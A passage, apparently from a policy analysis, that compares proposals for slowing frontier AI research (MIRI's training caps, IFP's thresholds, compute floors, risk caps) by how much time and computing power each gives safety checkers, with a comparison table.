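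This limits particular activities rather than capping capability. People who disagree about whether an intelligence explosion is possible could agree on it, since a sceptic would expect nobody to reach the threshold. But IFP leaves the thresholds to later analysis. If research sped up as quickly as the letter's signatories fear, officials could still be debating a threshold when a company passed it.

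Its immediate recommendations are meant to make measurement possible. They include at least $84 million a year for CAISI, the government's AI evaluation centre, and a data centre built so that outsiders can fully verify what runs there. These would be useful under nearly every design above, including MIRI's.

### Time and computing power for checkers

The designs differ a great deal in how much they would help validation to catch up.

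| Design | Time for checkers | Computing power for safety research |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity limit | Until developers reach a monitoring milestone, if they agree on one | No guaranteed share |
| MIRI's training caps | Years or decades | Chips freed from large training runs, but only small new models to test |
| All chips serve customers | As long as the stop lasts | None |
| 70% and 25% floors | Mostly at low capability | 25% |
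| 15% cap on capability research | About a year | Whatever the company chooses to move |
| Nine-month-old models | More at high capability | No guaranteed share |
| 1% monthly risk cap | Mostly when assessed risk is high | Whatever the company needs to lower its assessed risk |
| IFP's conditional rule | Depends on the incentives once a company crosses a threshold | Possibly, but it could go to customers instead |

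Only the 25% floor guarantees computing power for safety research. The stop in which all chips serve customers would take away the chips safety researchers have now, so they could read, argue and plan but not run experiments. The AI Futures Project would like to allow safety work during such a stop, but notes that regulators would then have to distinguish it from capability work. A perplexity limit without a monitoring milestone, or a nine-month rule without an exception for safety research, would also do little except slow capabilities.

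Extra computing power could help more than extra time. In the earlier illustration, the year gained from the 15% cap would clear only a quarter of the backlog at the original checking rate, even if the company stopped producing new results. If more chips and better tools made checking five times as fast, the same year would be more than enough. This would work for results that an experiment can confirm. For conceptual work, where people's reading and judgement limit how fast checking can go, the more useful part of the August proposal is its publication requirement, which would let outside researchers look for mistakes too.
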